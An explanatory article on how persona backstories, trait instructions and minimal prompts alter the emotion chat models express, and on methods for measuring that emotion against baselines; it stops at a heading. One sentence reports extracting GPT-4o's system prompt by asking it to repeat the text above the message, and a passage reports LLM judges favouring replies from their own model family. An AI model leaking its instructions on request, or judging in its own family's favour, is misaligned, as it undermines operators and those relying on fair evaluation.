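# How persona backstories and personality prompts change the emotions chat models express

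## What do persona, backstory and minimal prompt mean?

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model that developers have trained further to hold conversations, usually as a helpful assistant. Chat models can also play characters, such as companions in chat apps, figures in video games and simulated survey respondents. Whoever sets up a character writes instructions for it, from a single line to a life story, and these instructions can change the emotions in the replies. How much the emotions change, and for how long, matters to anyone who builds a product around a character's temperament. No large study appears to have varied only an emotional life story and then tracked the emotion in the replies over many turns. Most of what researchers know therefore comes from related comparisons, which use "persona" and "baseline" in several senses.

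### From text prediction to conversation

Developers build a chat model in two phases. In the first, pre-training, a neural network learns from a vast body of human writing to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to each token that could follow, which *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) writes as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). To produce a reply, software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete.

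To predict human writing well, a network has to learn patterns of belief, intention and desire as well as grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A plausible next sentence depends on David's ambitions and on what Linda doesn't know. By the end of pre-training, the network can continue text in the voice of a very wide range of people.

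The second phase, post-training, narrows that range. Developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", adjusting its parameters to make helpful, accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. The result is the default assistant, the character a chat model shows unless someone assigns it another.

To assign another persona, a developer usually writes a system prompt, a block of text that comes before the user's first message. The model predicts every token from all the text before it, including the system prompt, so a sentence about a dead brother affects the fiftieth reply as well as the first. By the fiftieth reply, that text also includes forty-nine earlier exchanges. Shanahan and colleagues expected the conversation to extend or even overwrite the short description in the system prompt.

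Post-training also teaches models to give the system prompt priority, and a persona depends on this learned habit. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, explain that system instructions are usually understood to apply throughout and override conflicting messages, but that models learn this precedence from examples and no code enforces it. They tested five models on an adventure-game prompt with between one and twenty if-then rules, and every model's pass rate fell towards zero as rules were added. The models dated from early 2025 and the rules concerned exact wording, so the results are weak evidence about whether a current model can stay gloomy.

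### One character, three prompts

A persona prompt instructs a model to speak as a particular character. Researchers use the term loosely. In *A Survey of Personality, Persona, and Profile in Conversational Agents and Chatbots*, Sutcliffe (2024) found authors using "personality" in one paragraph and "persona" in the next for the same concept, and gave up separating the two. For emotion, it is still useful to distinguish persona prompts that state a temperament from those that describe a life history.

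Take a fictional bus driver, Denise Harker. A developer who wants no character at all writes only "You are a helpful assistant." A developer who wants a nervous Denise can write a trait instruction, a short statement of personality without a life history: "You are Denise Harker. You are anxious and easily upset." Or the developer can write a backstory, a narrative of her life:

> You are Denise Harker, 54, a bus driver in Hull. You grew up over your father's chip shop with one brother, Colin, who was two years younger. He followed you everywhere and later drove the same routes. Your mother left when you were nine, and you and Colin talked about it with each other because your father wouldn't. You married at 23, divorced at 31 and have a grown daughter, Kerry, in Leeds, who phones on Sundays. Four years ago Colin had a heart attack at the depot and died before the ambulance came. He had swapped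 shifts with you so that you could go to Kerry's graduation. You went back to work after nine days because the flat was too quiet. You still have his thermos in your locker. You like crosswords, strong tea and the first run of the morning, when the bus is empty. You see few old friends.

Under each prompt, a user writes that they got a promotion they have wanted for two years and that it means moving away from their family. The replies below are invented for illustration.

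| Prompt | Invented reply |
|---|---|
| Generic assistant line | "Congratulations! Two years of effort have paid off, and it makes sense to have mixed feelings about the move. Would you like to talk through ways to stay close to your family, or start with the practical side?" |
| Trait instruction | "Oh. That's good, isn't it? But what if you get there and hate it and they've filled your old job? I'd be awake all night. Have you even told them yet?" |
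| Backstory | "Two years! Well done, you. My daughter's only in Leeds and I still mostly get her on Sundays, so put the visits in the diary before you go. My brother and I were always going to have a week away. We never booked it." |

Unlike the trait instruction, which names the emotion it is meant to produce, the backstory names no emotion. The model has to get a tone of voice from details such as a swapped shift, by continuing the text as people's writing about such lives tends to continue. Several continuations are plausible, and a brisk, cheerful Denise who never mentions Colin would fit the 150 words just as well. A backstory therefore gives a developer less direct control over emotion than an adjective does, whatever else it adds.

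Many trait instructions draw on the Big Five, the five dimensions most commonly used in personality psychology. Sutcliffe traces them to Warren Norman and Lewis Goldberg, who extended an earlier scheme by Hans Eysenck. Openness is curiosity and interest in new things, and conscientiousness is care and self-discipline. For dialogue, *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) describes extraversion as sociable, energetic and assertive, and agreeableness as cooperative, supportive, polite and empathetic. Neuroticism, a tendency toward worry, low mood and irritation, is the trait closest to emotion, and a prompt can ask for more of it with the words "anxious and easily upset". Experimenters can set a trait high or low and compare the results, as *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) does.

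Backstories have a less settled form. *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for first-person narratives of upbringing, formative experiences, work, relationships and values. Moon and colleagues had language models generate thousands of these narratives to simulate survey respondents. In one example, a narrator in their sixties recalls a mother who would spend the narrator's whole allowance on cheap red roses. The passage states an age and a childhood income, and implies an attitude to both.

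Two kinds of prompt are easy to confuse with a backstory. The first lists facts about a life with no story connecting them. The Persona-Chat dataset, which Sutcliffe describes, does this in five sentences, saying for example that the character is an artist, has four children and owns a new cat. The second kind is mainly a personality description. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026) uses second-person persona prompts of about 1,000 words, which describe the character's personality domain by domain, with typical emotional patterns and some biographical facts. Much of this text is trait instruction written out in full, so if such a prompt changes the emotional tone, we can't tell from the result alone whether the biographical facts or the personality description caused the change.

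### Words for the emotions themselves

Psychologists describe emotion in two main ways, and studies of chat models use both. One way uses continuous scales for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how activated or calm it is). Excitement and contentment are pleasant, while fear and sadness are unpleasant. Excitement and fear are high in arousal, while contentment and sadness are low.

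The other way is to sort emotions into kinds. The most common list comes from the psychologist Paul Ekman and has six "basic" emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Lisa Feldman Barrett, among others, disputes that emotions come in fixed universal kinds. Many datasets add labels such as love or gratitude, or a "neutral" category for text with no clear emotion.

The choice of measure affects what a comparison can detect. Denise's anxious reply is fearful, unpleasant and agitated. Her reply under the backstory starts warm and ends sad, and is quiet throughout. If only valence is measured, the warm opening and sad ending could cancel out, and the whole reply would score as neutral, close to the generic assistant's. Adding arousal would help separate fear from sadness, but a single score per reply would still miss the shift from warmth to sadness.

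### How minimal is a minimal prompt?

The claim that a backstory made Denise sadder needs a point of comparison. The natural one is a minimally prompted baseline, which is the same model with no persona or only a generic line, but researchers use that name for several different conditions.

Software may add text to a system prompt that the user leaves empty. *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) had to remove a knowledge cut-off and a date that the default template for Meta's Llama models inserts automatically. Consumer apps add much more. In July 2025, *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) asked GPT-4o to repeat the text above the message and got back a system prompt that began by identifying the model as ChatGPT, trained by OpenAI. An "unprompted" reply in an app is therefore usually shaped by a prompt the user did not write.

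The generic prompt "You are a helpful assistant." is different from an empty prompt, and these two papers use it differently. *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts* (2026) uses it as the baseline for a model's default emotional tone. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) uses an empty prompt as the baseline and treats the generic prompt as a persona, one of thirteen conditions it compares with that baseline.

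That disagreement may matter less than it seems. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared the internal activity of 17 models with and without various system prompts, counting a layer as altered when its similarity score fell below 0.95. Across the 14 smaller models, short persona prompts, such as a grumpy old man or a Shakespearean actor, altered about 50% of layers on average, while minimal prompts altered about 5%. Length does not explain the gap, since the persona prompts averaged only about 14 tokens. The effect also varied among the largest models, with personas altering 82% of layers in Llama-3.1-70B and 33% in Qwen-2.5-72B. These results suggest that adding any character changes a model's internal activity much more than switching between minimal prompts does. However, they don't measure emotion, and small internal changes could still shift a reply's warmth.

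A name alone is enough to set up a persona. *Many Are My Names* (2026) gives its role-played characters no description beyond "You are X." and compares them with the default assistant in emotional situations. If the character is famous, the name also draws on what the model already knows. *ACTOR* (2026) found that every model played characters more accurately when given the book titles and character names that had previously been withheld, because the names gave access to what the models had learned about the books. "You are Hamlet" therefore implies a bereavement that the prompt doesn't mention. An unknown name such as "Denise Harker" carries at most some associations of sex, age and class, but even these may affect the emotion a model expresses. The sentiment-control study included the bare names "Lisa" and "Paul" to check whether gender stereotypes alter the emotion in the text.

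The most careful baseline keeps the character's situation and removes the personality. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replays novels and scripts with models in the roles, then reruns individual decisions with the character description cut down to a name, a location and factual memories. The model still has the facts it needs to respond coherently to the scene. But Colin's death is a factual memory, so this kind of baseline could leave the loss in place and remove only Denise's temperament. A small difference between the two versions would then not show that the loss had little effect. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (2026) uses "without personality" in an even weaker sense, for character prompts that lack only an added set of Big Five information.

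Comparing the full Denise prompt with an empty one changes too much at once, because her name, age, job, region, family and bereavement all disappear together. The cleanest test of the loss would keep the 150-word prompt the same, except that Colin would be alive and driving the number 5.

### Expressed emotion and the role-play view

These comparisons concern expressed emotion, which is the emotion that readers or measuring tools find in a model's text, whatever its cause. They don't require a view on whether the model feels anything. Felt emotion is an experience, and a sad sentence from a model is poor evidence of one, because the model was trained on billions of sad sentences.

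The standard argument for keeping the two apart comes from Shanahan and colleagues, who built on an earlier essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus. They proposed treating a dialogue system as playing a role. Given a description of a character and some conversation, the model produces what someone fitting that description would plausibly say next. On this account, we can talk about Denise's grief as we would talk about grief in a novel, without attributing grief to the network.

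They also argued that a language model is more like an improviser than an actor who studies a part and commits to it. The model keeps a range of possible characters open and narrows it as the text grows, which matters for long conversations. Their example is the game of twenty questions. A model that claims to have thought of an object has not settled on one, so if the user regenerates the final answer, a different object may appear that fits all the earlier replies equally well. By the same reasoning, whether Denise blames herself for the swapped shift is not settled before the conversation gets there.

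The 2023 paper dealt with models fresh from pre-training and left open how far its account applies after post-training. Marks and colleagues argue that it largely still applies. In their view, post-training refines one character, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. Anthropic, where the three work, tells a general audience that users are talking "not to the AI itself but to a character". If so, the minimally prompted baseline is itself a persona with a temperament, which need not be emotionally flat. Moon and colleagues chose pre-trained models in 2024 because, in their experience, models with assistant training had a "single helpful, largely unemotional voice". Marks and colleagues report that assistants often express frustration or distress, although they know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly reward it. They caution that, if developers did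 not intervene, such expressions would probably imitate what is common in the training text and need not be authentic.

Some evidence from research on models' beliefs fits the role-play view. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, 2026) prompted Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. They used probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to track which statements the model represented as true. The model stayed in character on every identity question, but its internal representation of truth changed little. Internal representations of emotion may behave differently.

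The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the role-play description for the default assistant. In a debate recounted in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, he holds that Claude "realizes" the assistant and does not merely play it. His paper *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* speaks of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", a weaker claim than saying that models have feelings. Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the persona selection model, replied that the same model will also continue a transcript as John F. Kennedy, and asked how the two cases differ. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* answers that a model playing the Assistant meets users, files and code that fit the role, whereas a model playing Kennedy can't phone his wife and can write Python, neither of which fits Kennedy. The Denise persona has the same mismatch. If a user asks her to fix a spreadsheet and she does it perfectly in four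 seconds, the conversation now contains evidence that the user isn't talking to a bus driver, and the next reply has to follow from that text as well as from the 150 words about Hull.

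## How is expressed emotion measured against a baseline?

To find out whether Denise's backstory changes her tone, a researcher needs a score for each reply and a second set of replies for comparison. The score can come from a word list, a trained classifier, another language model, human readers or the chat model's own answers to a questionnaire, and these methods can give different results for the same text. The comparison replies can also differ from Denise's for reasons unrelated to her backstory.

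### Counting emotional words

The simplest instruments are word lists. *Psycholinguistic Analyses in Software Engineering Text* (2025) describes Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which James Pennebaker and colleagues developed to analyse personal essays. LIWC gives the percentage of words in a text that fall into each category, such as affect or social processes. *You've Changed* (2025) describes both LIWC and VADER. VADER gives each word in its dictionary a weight and applies five rules to adjust for features such as negation and exclamation marks. It produces one score per text, from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive).

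Word lists take little compute and give the same answer every time, but they miss a lot. *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* (2026) points out that LIWC can't model context, the scope of a negation or the structure of a conversation, so it still counts "sad" in "I'm not sad any more". VADER handles simple negation, but neither tool can detect the sorrow in "We never booked it", the last line of Denise's backstory reply, because none of its words express sadness. A trait instruction tends to bring out words such as "worried" and "awful", while a backstory tends to convey emotion more through details such as the unbooked holiday. Word lists are therefore likely to underestimate the effect of a backstory relative to that of a trait instruction.

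Sentiment scorers such as VADER can count politeness as positive emotion. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o's sentences averaged 0.26 on VADER, against 0.14 for the human text. Some of that gap could come from polite phrases, since "Happy to help!" scores as positive whatever the rest of the reply is like.

### Classifiers and LLM judges

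A classifier trained on texts that people have labelled returns a probability for each emotion. Its accuracy depends on how closely new text resembles its training text. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier trained on GoEmotions, a dataset of 58,011 Reddit comments with 27 emotion labels plus neutral. Its labels were much closer to those of human annotators than the labels of four general-purpose language models were. But the test comments came from the same dataset, so the result may not hold for text unlike Reddit comments, such as a grieving bus driver's chat.

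Classifiers also make many mistakes. One used in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) had a reported accuracy of 66%, compared with about 14% for guessing. Errors that fall equally on both sets of replies mostly make the difference between them harder to detect, but if the classifier mistakes Denise's bluntness for anger, it creates a difference that readers wouldn't find.

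An LLM judge is a language model that rates or labels another model's text. It can read the whole conversation, so it may connect the holiday that never happened with the dead brother. Inoshita and colleagues' four judges, all small models, agreed with people most on gratitude and love, which writers often state explicitly, and least on approval and realization. Three of them applied the disapproval and annoyance labels too often and the neutral label too rarely. On a second dataset, the judges' valence ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.49 to 0.67, but their arousal ratings only at 0.19 to 0.34, so a judge like these could easily miss the difference between an anxious Denise and a gloomy one. Agreement is higher on simpler material. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), GPT-4o's ratings of photographs correlated with people's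 at 0.89 for valence and 0.81 for arousal, although its repeated ratings varied less than those of different people.

The order, length and sentiment of replies all sway LLM judges, according to earlier findings listed in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). Many judges also favour text from models like themselves. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge one another's replies, and each family's replies got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three. Familiarity seems to be part of the reason, since each token of same-family text was about twice as predictable to the judge, and adjusting for predictability shrank the effect by 61%. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tested judges on medical answers, hiding the author's identity removed only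 about 8% of the bias.

These results are about which reply a judge prefers, and nobody has shown that they apply to emotion labels. When one judge scores the same model with and without a persona, subtracting the scores removes any constant bias, but the bias may differ between the two conditions. A judge from the same family as the model was probably trained on much more text in the default assistant's style than in Denise's, and it may score the familiar style as neutral. Using a judge from another family reduces that risk, and human ratings of a sample of replies would show how much remains.

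### Human raters and questionnaires

Human ratings are the natural reference for expressed emotion because it is partly defined by what readers find in a text. But readers often disagree. In GoEmotions, three to five annotators labeled each comment, and they all chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of comments. A majority vote hides this disagreement. If half the readers call Denise's reply warm and half call it sad, that split is a useful result.

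The wording of the question raters are asked also matters. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), raters gave GPT-4 Turbo's replies to 101 Reddit posts an average of 4.18 for empathy, against 3.71 for replies by people with a psychology background. These ratings measure how well a reply responds to someone else's feelings, so a reply can score highly while expressing almost no emotion of its own.

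A researcher can also give the model a questionnaire instead of rating its replies. This is quick and yields very consistent answers, but they may not reflect how the model writes. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about typical chat model behaviour and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. Human raters then judged samples of the models' ordinary replies. Across five traits, the questionnaire scores correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average, while human raters and LLM judges correlated at 0.51. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's questionnaire answers indicated that it was far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

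On one trait, responsiveness, the questionnaire agreed much better with LLM judges (0.53) than with people (0.18), so a researcher who checked it only against LLM judges would have thought it worked. This result is only suggestive, since it comes from 25 models, and the traits were not emotions. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) had more success with three psychological scales and nine models. Emotional features of the generated text predicted the scale scores, and the link partly carried over to free-form diaries. Questionnaire scores may therefore be informative about some kinds of writing, but finding out how Denise sounds in a chat still requires scoring the chat itself.

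### Three million ChatGPT conversations

For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI used LLM judges to run about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations, which no person read. Each of the 25 classifiers is a written question, such as whether the assistant's message uses a pet name, which a language model answers with yes, no or unsure.

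Five broad classifiers first check a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. Twenty narrower ones check the user's messages, the assistant's messages or an exchange between them, and each runs only if a related broad classifier is positive. This saves computing power, because most conversations contain little emotion, but it means that whether the assistant's tone is measured depends on the topic. If a persona turned wistful while giving out bus times, its messages might never be checked. Even if they were, the classifiers for assistant messages detect relational cues such as pet names, personal questions and claims of sentience, and have no category for sadness or worry.

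Phang and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with 981 people, where the narrow classifiers usually ran message by message and one positive message made the whole conversation positive. Under that rule, small errors add up. With a false alarm on 1% of messages, a conversation of 10 messages has a 10% chance of a false positive, and one of 100 messages has a 63% chance. Phang and colleagues tested a correction, which gives the probability that a random sample of K messages would include at least one positive:

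> adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here N is the number of messages checked, m is the number of positives, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With K = 10, one positive in 50 messages gives a score of 0.2 instead of 1. The correction lowered the heaviest users' scores relative to everyone else's, but the overall pattern changed little.

The trial also shows why the choice of comparison matters. In ordinary use, voice conversations set off most classifiers three to ten times as often as text conversations. When the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, the assistant classifiers fired more often in text than in either voice condition. Phang and colleagues suggest that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. Self-selection could also skew a comparison between users of a company's companion character and users of its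 default assistant, because those users chose which one to talk to.

The two voice conditions differed only in a trait instruction. One prompt told the model to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and to express its feelings openly, and the other told it to be "formal, composed, and efficient". The engaging prompt triggered the assistant classifiers more often. But no group used the voice mode with its ordinary personality, so we can't tell from the trial whether the engaging prompt added emotion or the formal one removed it.

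### From scores to a difference

Once the replies have scores, the most direct comparison is a paired difference. Both versions of the model receive the same n messages, and for each message i the researcher subtracts the baseline score from the persona score, then averages:

> dᵢ = sᵢ(persona) − sᵢ(baseline)
>
> mean difference = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

Pairing replies to the same message removes the message's effect, since almost any persona would reply cheerfully to news of a promotion. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) applies the same calculation to task completion, using the average of three neutral runs as the baseline.

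If the scores are labels such as joy or sadness, there is nothing to subtract for a single reply. Instead the researcher can compare two emotion distributions, which give the share of replies under each label. Inoshita and colleagues used Jensen-Shannon divergence for this. For distributions P and Q, where pₖ and qₖ are the shares for emotion k and mₖ is the average of the two:

> JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ / mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ log₂(qₖ / mₖ)

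The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no emotion in common. A share of zero adds nothing to its sum.

In this invented example, Denise and the generic assistant each answer four messages. The valence scores run from −1 to +1.

| User's message | Assistant | Denise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I got the promotion!" | 0.6, joy | 0.8, joy | +0.2 |
| "My brother's coming to stay." | 0.6, joy | −0.2, sadness | −0.8 |
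| "Which bus goes to the station?" | 0.0, neutral | 0.2, neutral | +0.2 |
| "I cancelled on an old friend again." | 0.0, neutral | −0.4, sadness | −0.4 |

The differences add up to −0.8, so the mean difference is −0.2. Denise is a little less positive overall, and the whole drop comes from the two messages that touch on her own life.

The divergence is calculated by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. The assistant's distribution is 50% joy, 0% sadness and 50% neutral, and Denise's is 25% joy, 50% sadness and 25% neutral. The average is therefore 37.5% joy, 25% sadness and 37.5% neutral. Denise's divergence from the average is 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.375) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.375), or about 0.21. The assistant's is 2 × 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.375), or about 0.42. The mean of these two values is the divergence between the distributions, about 0.31.

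That number doesn't show which emotion Denise shifted toward, so it would still be 0.31 if she had been angry instead of sad in those two replies. It also doesn't show which message drew which emotion, so she could get the same score if she were sad about the bus and cheerful about the brother.

Some of any difference between runs is due to chance, because the software draws each token at random. If a second run of the generic assistant gave one joyful reply where the first gave a neutral one, the divergence between the two baseline runs would be about 0.05, even though neither used a persona. Divergence can't be negative, so random variation can only push it above zero. Comparing two baseline runs shows how large a difference has to be before it counts as an effect of the persona.

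Repeating the same prompt helps only with this kind of luck. *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation* (da Silva, Minetto et al., 2026) had a model label the sentiment of 50 city photographs under 24 personas, with 50 runs for each combination of persona and photograph. The randomness setting was low, and for half of the combinations at least 98% of the runs gave the same label. The study's almost 60,000 labels still covered only 50 photographs. Denise would learn more from 40 different messages with five replies each than from four messages with 50 replies each.

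Reply length can also affect how much emotion is measured. A default assistant might write three paragraphs where Denise writes three lines. One sad word makes up 10% of a ten-word reply and 1% of a hundred-word reply, so a percentage makes the short reply look sadder. A rule that counts any sad sentence tends to make the long reply look sadder, because it has more sentences. LLM judges don't necessarily correct for length. In Contreras's study, their verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. A researcher can score each sentence separately or compare replies of similar length. Asking for equal length in both prompts is riskier, because being brief may be part of the character.

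### When the conversations diverge

These comparisons assume that both versions answer the same message, which is true only of the first turn in a live conversation. If Denise mentions her brother, the user might ask what happened to him. If the generic assistant offers to help plan visits home, the user might ask about train fares. By the tenth turn, one conversation could be about a death and the other about train fares. The comparison is then between whole conversations, and a low score for Denise partly reflects the subject.

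That may be the right comparison for a product developer, since customers experience whole conversations. But it requires users who react, and real users are expensive. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built simulated users in *TurnFlow* to test how models handle changing requests. They found that a language model with full control of the simulated user could drift from its scenario or reveal facts too early, so they used fixed rules to decide what the user does next and let a language model choose only the words. An emotion study would need similar control, because a very sympathetic simulated user could keep Denise talking about Colin.

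A researcher can instead freeze the conversation history, swap Denise's prompt for the generic line, and regenerate a single reply while everything else stays the same. *ANIMASK* reruns single decisions in much this way. *Persistent Personas* (2025) also freezes the history, cutting finished dialogues at several points and asking new questions after each fragment. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), a platform for testing software that chooses which model answers each turn, separates replayed conversations from interactive ones because a reply can change what the user asks next.

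However, the frozen history still contains everything Denise has said. Let S(p, h) be the average score of a reply under prompt p after history h. Let D be Denise's prompt and B the baseline, and let h_D and h_B be the histories that each produced. The full difference at a given turn then splits in two:

> S(D, h_D) − S(B, h_B) = [S(D, h_D) − S(B, h_D)] + [S(B, h_D) − S(B, h_B)]

The frozen test measures the first bracket. The second bracket is the effect of the earlier conversation. Suppose that at turn 20 Denise scores −0.4, while the generic prompt scores −0.3 when it continues her conversation and +0.3 in a conversation of its own. Of the full difference of −0.7, −0.1 comes from the prompt at that turn and −0.6 from the earlier conversation. Someone who ran only the frozen test might conclude that the backstory had worn off, even though it had produced the conversation that was keeping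 the tone low.

Researchers can remove some of those traces. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed users' recorded messages but replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged." On tasks such as coding and maths, this raised normalized scores by an average of 0.027. To check that the shorter history wasn't responsible, they repeated the placeholder until it matched the length of each original reply, and got almost the same result. On one model they also reran unedited conversations, because regenerating replies can change the outcome by itself. The same method would delete Denise's sad sentences, but a user's "I'm so sorry about Colin" would stay. As Li and colleagues note, it also leaves out how users would have adapted to different replies.

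A history written by a third model can also influence the replies being measured. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a strong model's fixed replies could help other models keep track of a user's constraints, while a weaker model's could make them drift from those constraints again. A script full of cheerful assistant replies might likewise make Denise sound more cheerful.

### Baselines that change more than the persona

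Even in a single turn, the prompt without a persona can differ from the persona prompt in more than the persona. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) asked four models to react to news headlines by picking words such as "happy", "neutral" or "unhappy" on six scales. Their net sentiment score was the share of positive answers minus the share of negative ones. The runs without a persona covered 1,000 false and 1,000 true headlines, while the persona runs covered a random 300 of each. Because the smaller set was random, this mismatch mainly adds noise.

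A bigger problem is that the baseline and persona prompts were worded differently. The baseline prompt said "imagine you are capable of emotions". The persona prompt told the model to pretend to be, for example, a 25-year-old Black male, and omitted the line about emotions. If the personas had seemed calmer than the baseline, the missing line could have been the reason. AlDahoul and colleagues recognise this and treat the baseline as descriptive only. Their other results show how much wording can matter. When they added that a false headline had been confirmed as false, and asked the model to reflect on that, the share of "confident" answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 22% to 99.6%.

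The comparison between personas is much stronger, because those prompts differed only in age, race and gender. In 82 of 84 statistically significant comparisons, the models gave Black personas more negative emotions than White ones. The gap was about as large on headlines unrelated to race.

AlDahoul and colleagues ran every prompt six times with the answer options in different orders, and kept an answer only if at least four runs agreed. This guards against order effects, but it discards the cases where a model's answers vary most. For one model, Nemotron 3 Nano, the number of usable confidence ratings for false headlines fell from 751 to 369 when the prompt called them false, so the averages with and without that label come partly from different headlines.

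In da Silva and colleagues' study of city photographs, the "no persona" prompt told the model that it was "an impartial image annotator" and should judge objectively, which could well push it towards the middle of the scale. Under the personas, 77.8% of labels were at the extremes, either "negative" or "positive" with no "slightly" attached, compared with 65% to 66% without a persona and 35.3% among human annotators. Personas seem to make the model's judgements more extreme, but the difference from the baseline may partly reflect the instruction to be impartial. The amounts of data were also uneven, with about 1,194 labels per photograph under the personas and five in each of the two versions of the baseline, one with extended reasoning and one without.

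Comparisons among the 24 personas avoid this problem because all of them used the same template. On a scale from −2 to +2, low-income personas averaged −0.32 and high-income ones −0.04. Empathetic personas averaged −0.08, analytical ones −0.21 and pragmatic ones −0.25, while gender made no measurable difference. To compare the personas with no persona, da Silva and colleagues would need to run the same labelling task without an opening description. If about 65% of the resulting labels were extreme, the personas would be responsible for the gap, whereas a figure closer to 78% would mean the word "impartial" was responsible.

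## What emotions does a minimally prompted model show?

A baseline that differs from the persona prompt only by omitting the persona can still have an emotional tone. With few or no instructions, chat models mostly write in a pleasant, even tone. In a study from the German Aerospace Center, unprompted replies ranged from neutral to joyful. But the tone varies with the model and the situation, and some models' replies have become despairing over an arithmetic puzzle.

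### More cheerful than people

*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations simulated with eight GPT, Llama and DeepSeek models to conversations between people. In each of 4,400 simulated chatrooms, copies of one model took turns writing two or three sentences on a topic such as government surveillance. The human conversations came from Persona-Chat and from Topical-Chat, where pairs of crowd workers discuss articles and facts they were given.

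The models' messages scored significantly more positive on VADER than the human ones. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, which work through intermediate steps before answering, scored lower than the other six. The scores for o3 did not differ significantly from those of the people in Topical-Chat. Bian and colleagues suggest that reasoning may interrupt a learned habit of pleasing the reader. That is possible, but two models are too few to show it, and they also differ from the others in how their developers trained them.

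The models' higher VADER scores suggest agreeable, polite text rather than joyful text, because on LIWC the models used fewer emotional words than people did, and fewer words of disagreement and negation. When Bian and colleagues enlarged the groups of Llama 3.1 8B beyond five participants, average sentiment kept rising, perhaps because each copy was answering other agreeable messages.

One possible cause of the cheerful tone is the ratings used in post-training. In PRISM and UltraFeedback, two collections of rated model replies that developers can use for this training, replies rated above the midpoint of the scale were more positive than those rated below it. A model that learns from such ratings could pick up the cheerful tone along with whatever else made the replies good. This is only a correlation, and nobody tested it by retraining a model on ratings that favour gloomier replies.

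The study also gave every participant a short social role, so it isn't a pure test of the minimally prompted baseline. Some roles came from Persona-Chat, including a woman who is still in love with her ex-boyfriend. The models wrote the rest, which tended to be professionals such as marketing coordinators. The study had no run without roles, so we can't tell how much of the cheerfulness came from them.

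### Calm self-descriptions

The psychologists Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff asked seven models and 70 people to describe themselves in German, according to Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* (November 2026). They used questionnaires and open questions about interests, hopes and behavior under stress. Each model answered ten times, giving 70 texts to compare with the 70 human ones.

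In their questionnaire answers, the models came out as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did, and their profiles changed little between runs. The people wrote more often about feelings, leisure and relationships. Ten human raters who judged personality from the texts alone scored the models higher than the people on every trait, most notably emotional stability, so the impression of calm did not depend on the models' own questionnaire answers.

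*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports that GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored lower than people on neuroticism, the opposite of emotional stability. Across 20 runs of a Big Five questionnaire, the models averaged between 1.96 and 2.11 on a five-point scale, more than one standard deviation below the human average of 3.04 (SD 0.88). For agreeableness, they averaged about 4.3, compared with 3.66 for people.

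These profiles depend on how researchers obtain them. The Mainz study tested seven models, the newest of which was Gemini 2.5, and collected all answers in German. Language may matter, since *Selon cette nouvelle étude, les chatbots IA changent de "personnalité" selon la langue employée* (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026) reports that five models showed different personalities in different languages. Contreras also found that the questionnaire answers of 25 models gave little indication of how they wrote. *The Personality Illusion* likewise found that self-reported traits do not reliably predict what models do.

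Gemini 2.5 was among the seven models that, taken together, described themselves as very stable. But when a user kept rejecting its answers to a puzzle, Gemini 2.5 Pro called its own performance "abysmal".

### Eight turns of "wrong"

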